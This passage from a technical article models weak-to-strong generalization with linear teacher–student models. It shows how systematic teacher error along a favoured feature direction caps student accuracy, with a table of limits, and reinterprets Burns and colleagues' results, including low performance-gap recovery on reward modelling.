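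To add such an error to the two-level model, let *z*₁ be the feature that defines the true label, *z*₂ another favoured feature, and *e* a combination of unfavoured ones, all scaled to variance 1. The teacher's score is

T = ρ·*z*₁ + √(φ(1 − ρ²))·*z*₂ + √((1 − φ)(1 − ρ²))·*e*.

As before, ρ is the alignment. The new quantity φ is the share of the teacher's error variance along the wrong favoured direction.

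The student learns *z*₁ and *z*₂ equally well because they have the same variance, and it learns almost none of *e*. With enough labels to make sampling noise negligible, its ratio of signal to error is

(1/√φ) · ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

which is the teacher's ratio divided by √φ. The table shows the resulting limits on the student's accuracy. The last column includes sampling noise and uses the student from the worked example, with 158,489 weak labels.

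| Share of error along one favoured direction (φ) | Limit, 60% teacher | Limit, 75% teacher | Limit, 90% teacher | 75% teacher, 158,489 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 96.8% | 99.0% | 91.6% |
| 10% | 75.4% | 90.3% | 96.7% | 87.8% |
| 50% | 63.7% | 80.4% | 92.8% | 79.5% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 74.5% |

A small systematic error matters more when the teacher is less accurate. For the student's accuracy to approach 100% while the teacher's approaches 50%, φ, the share of the teacher's error variance that lies along a favoured wrong direction, must be much smaller than ρ². For a teacher that is right 51% of the time, ρ² is about 0.001, so φ must be well under 0.1%. Wu and Sahai's teacher meets this condition because it learned from correct labels, but a human supervisor with a consistent bias would not.

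The limits are lower if the student represents the wrong direction more strongly than the true one. If the wrong direction has twice the variance of the true one and φ is 50%, a teacher with 75% accuracy can train a student to at most 70% accuracy, however many labels it provides.

A more accurate teacher is not necessarily better either. In the table, a 75% accurate teacher with φ = 1% can train a better student than a 90% accurate teacher with φ = 50%. Li and Cai prove a general version of this for squared error and students that learn the closest match within their own features. If we know only the size of the teacher's error, the student's error could be as low as with correct labels, or higher by the teacher's full error. In their example, two teachers have the same average error of 5 and the same distribution of error over directions, but the student's error is 3 with one and 6 with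 the other, depending on whether the student can represent the direction with the larger error.

Using several supervisors helps only with errors they do not share. Li and Cai show that disagreements among supervisors reveal how their errors differ, but not the error common to all of them. For example, if every rater is impressed by a confident tone, their agreement makes them look reliable even though they share the same bias.

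Some correct labels can supply the missing information. Li and Cai calculate how many are needed to choose the best weighting of several supervisors. The number depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on how many features the student has. The number of unresolved differences is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors, so a modest number of labels can be enough even for a very large model. But the best weighting may still leave a shared error, and removing it would require correct labels that also train or correct the student.

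### The original experiments reconsidered

Several results from Burns and colleagues fit the linear models. In these models, either a finite number of labels or a systematic error of the kind just described leads to partial recovery of the performance gap. Nearly all the models predict partial recovery, so observing it is only weak support for any one of them.

The rise and fall of true accuracy during training is more informative because it fits the early-stopping models, whereas Wu and Sahai's theorem covers only the fully trained student.

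When Burns and colleagues included the teacher's answer in the question, the gain almost disappeared. In the linear models, this corresponds to adding a strong feature that gives the weak label directly. The student could then learn the teacher's errors as easily as the truth, as in the last row of the table.

A systematic error could also explain why PGR sometimes fell as the student grew. Suppose a teacher is 75% accurate and every student trained on its labels reaches only 80.4%. A student that would reach 90% with correct labels then has a PGR of 0.36, while a larger one that would reach 95% has a PGR of 0.27, although the two are equally accurate when trained on the weak labels.

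The linear models allow two explanations for the poor results on reward modelling. First, human preferences may lie mostly outside the student's strong directions. The student then does badly with both weak and correct labels, and because both accuracies have the same limit, PGR need not be low. Second, the teacher's errors may lie along the student's strong directions. In that case only the student trained on weak labels does badly, so PGR is low. Within the linear models, a PGR of about 10% therefore suggests that the cause is the teacher's errors or too few labels. This inference is less secure for the actual experiments, since fine-tuning on correct labels can also improve the features and so raise the ceiling.

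Later results from Yao and colleagues and from Wen and colleagues on preference data show that the difficulty can be at least partly overcome. In the second case, the weak labels and the student's representation together must have contained much more information than earlier methods extracted.

The benchmark datasets include true labels, so researchers could measure φ for reward modelling by regressing the teacher's errors on the student's high-variance directions. A value near 1 would support the explanation based on systematic errors, while a value near 0 would mean the linear models' failure on this task needs another explanation.
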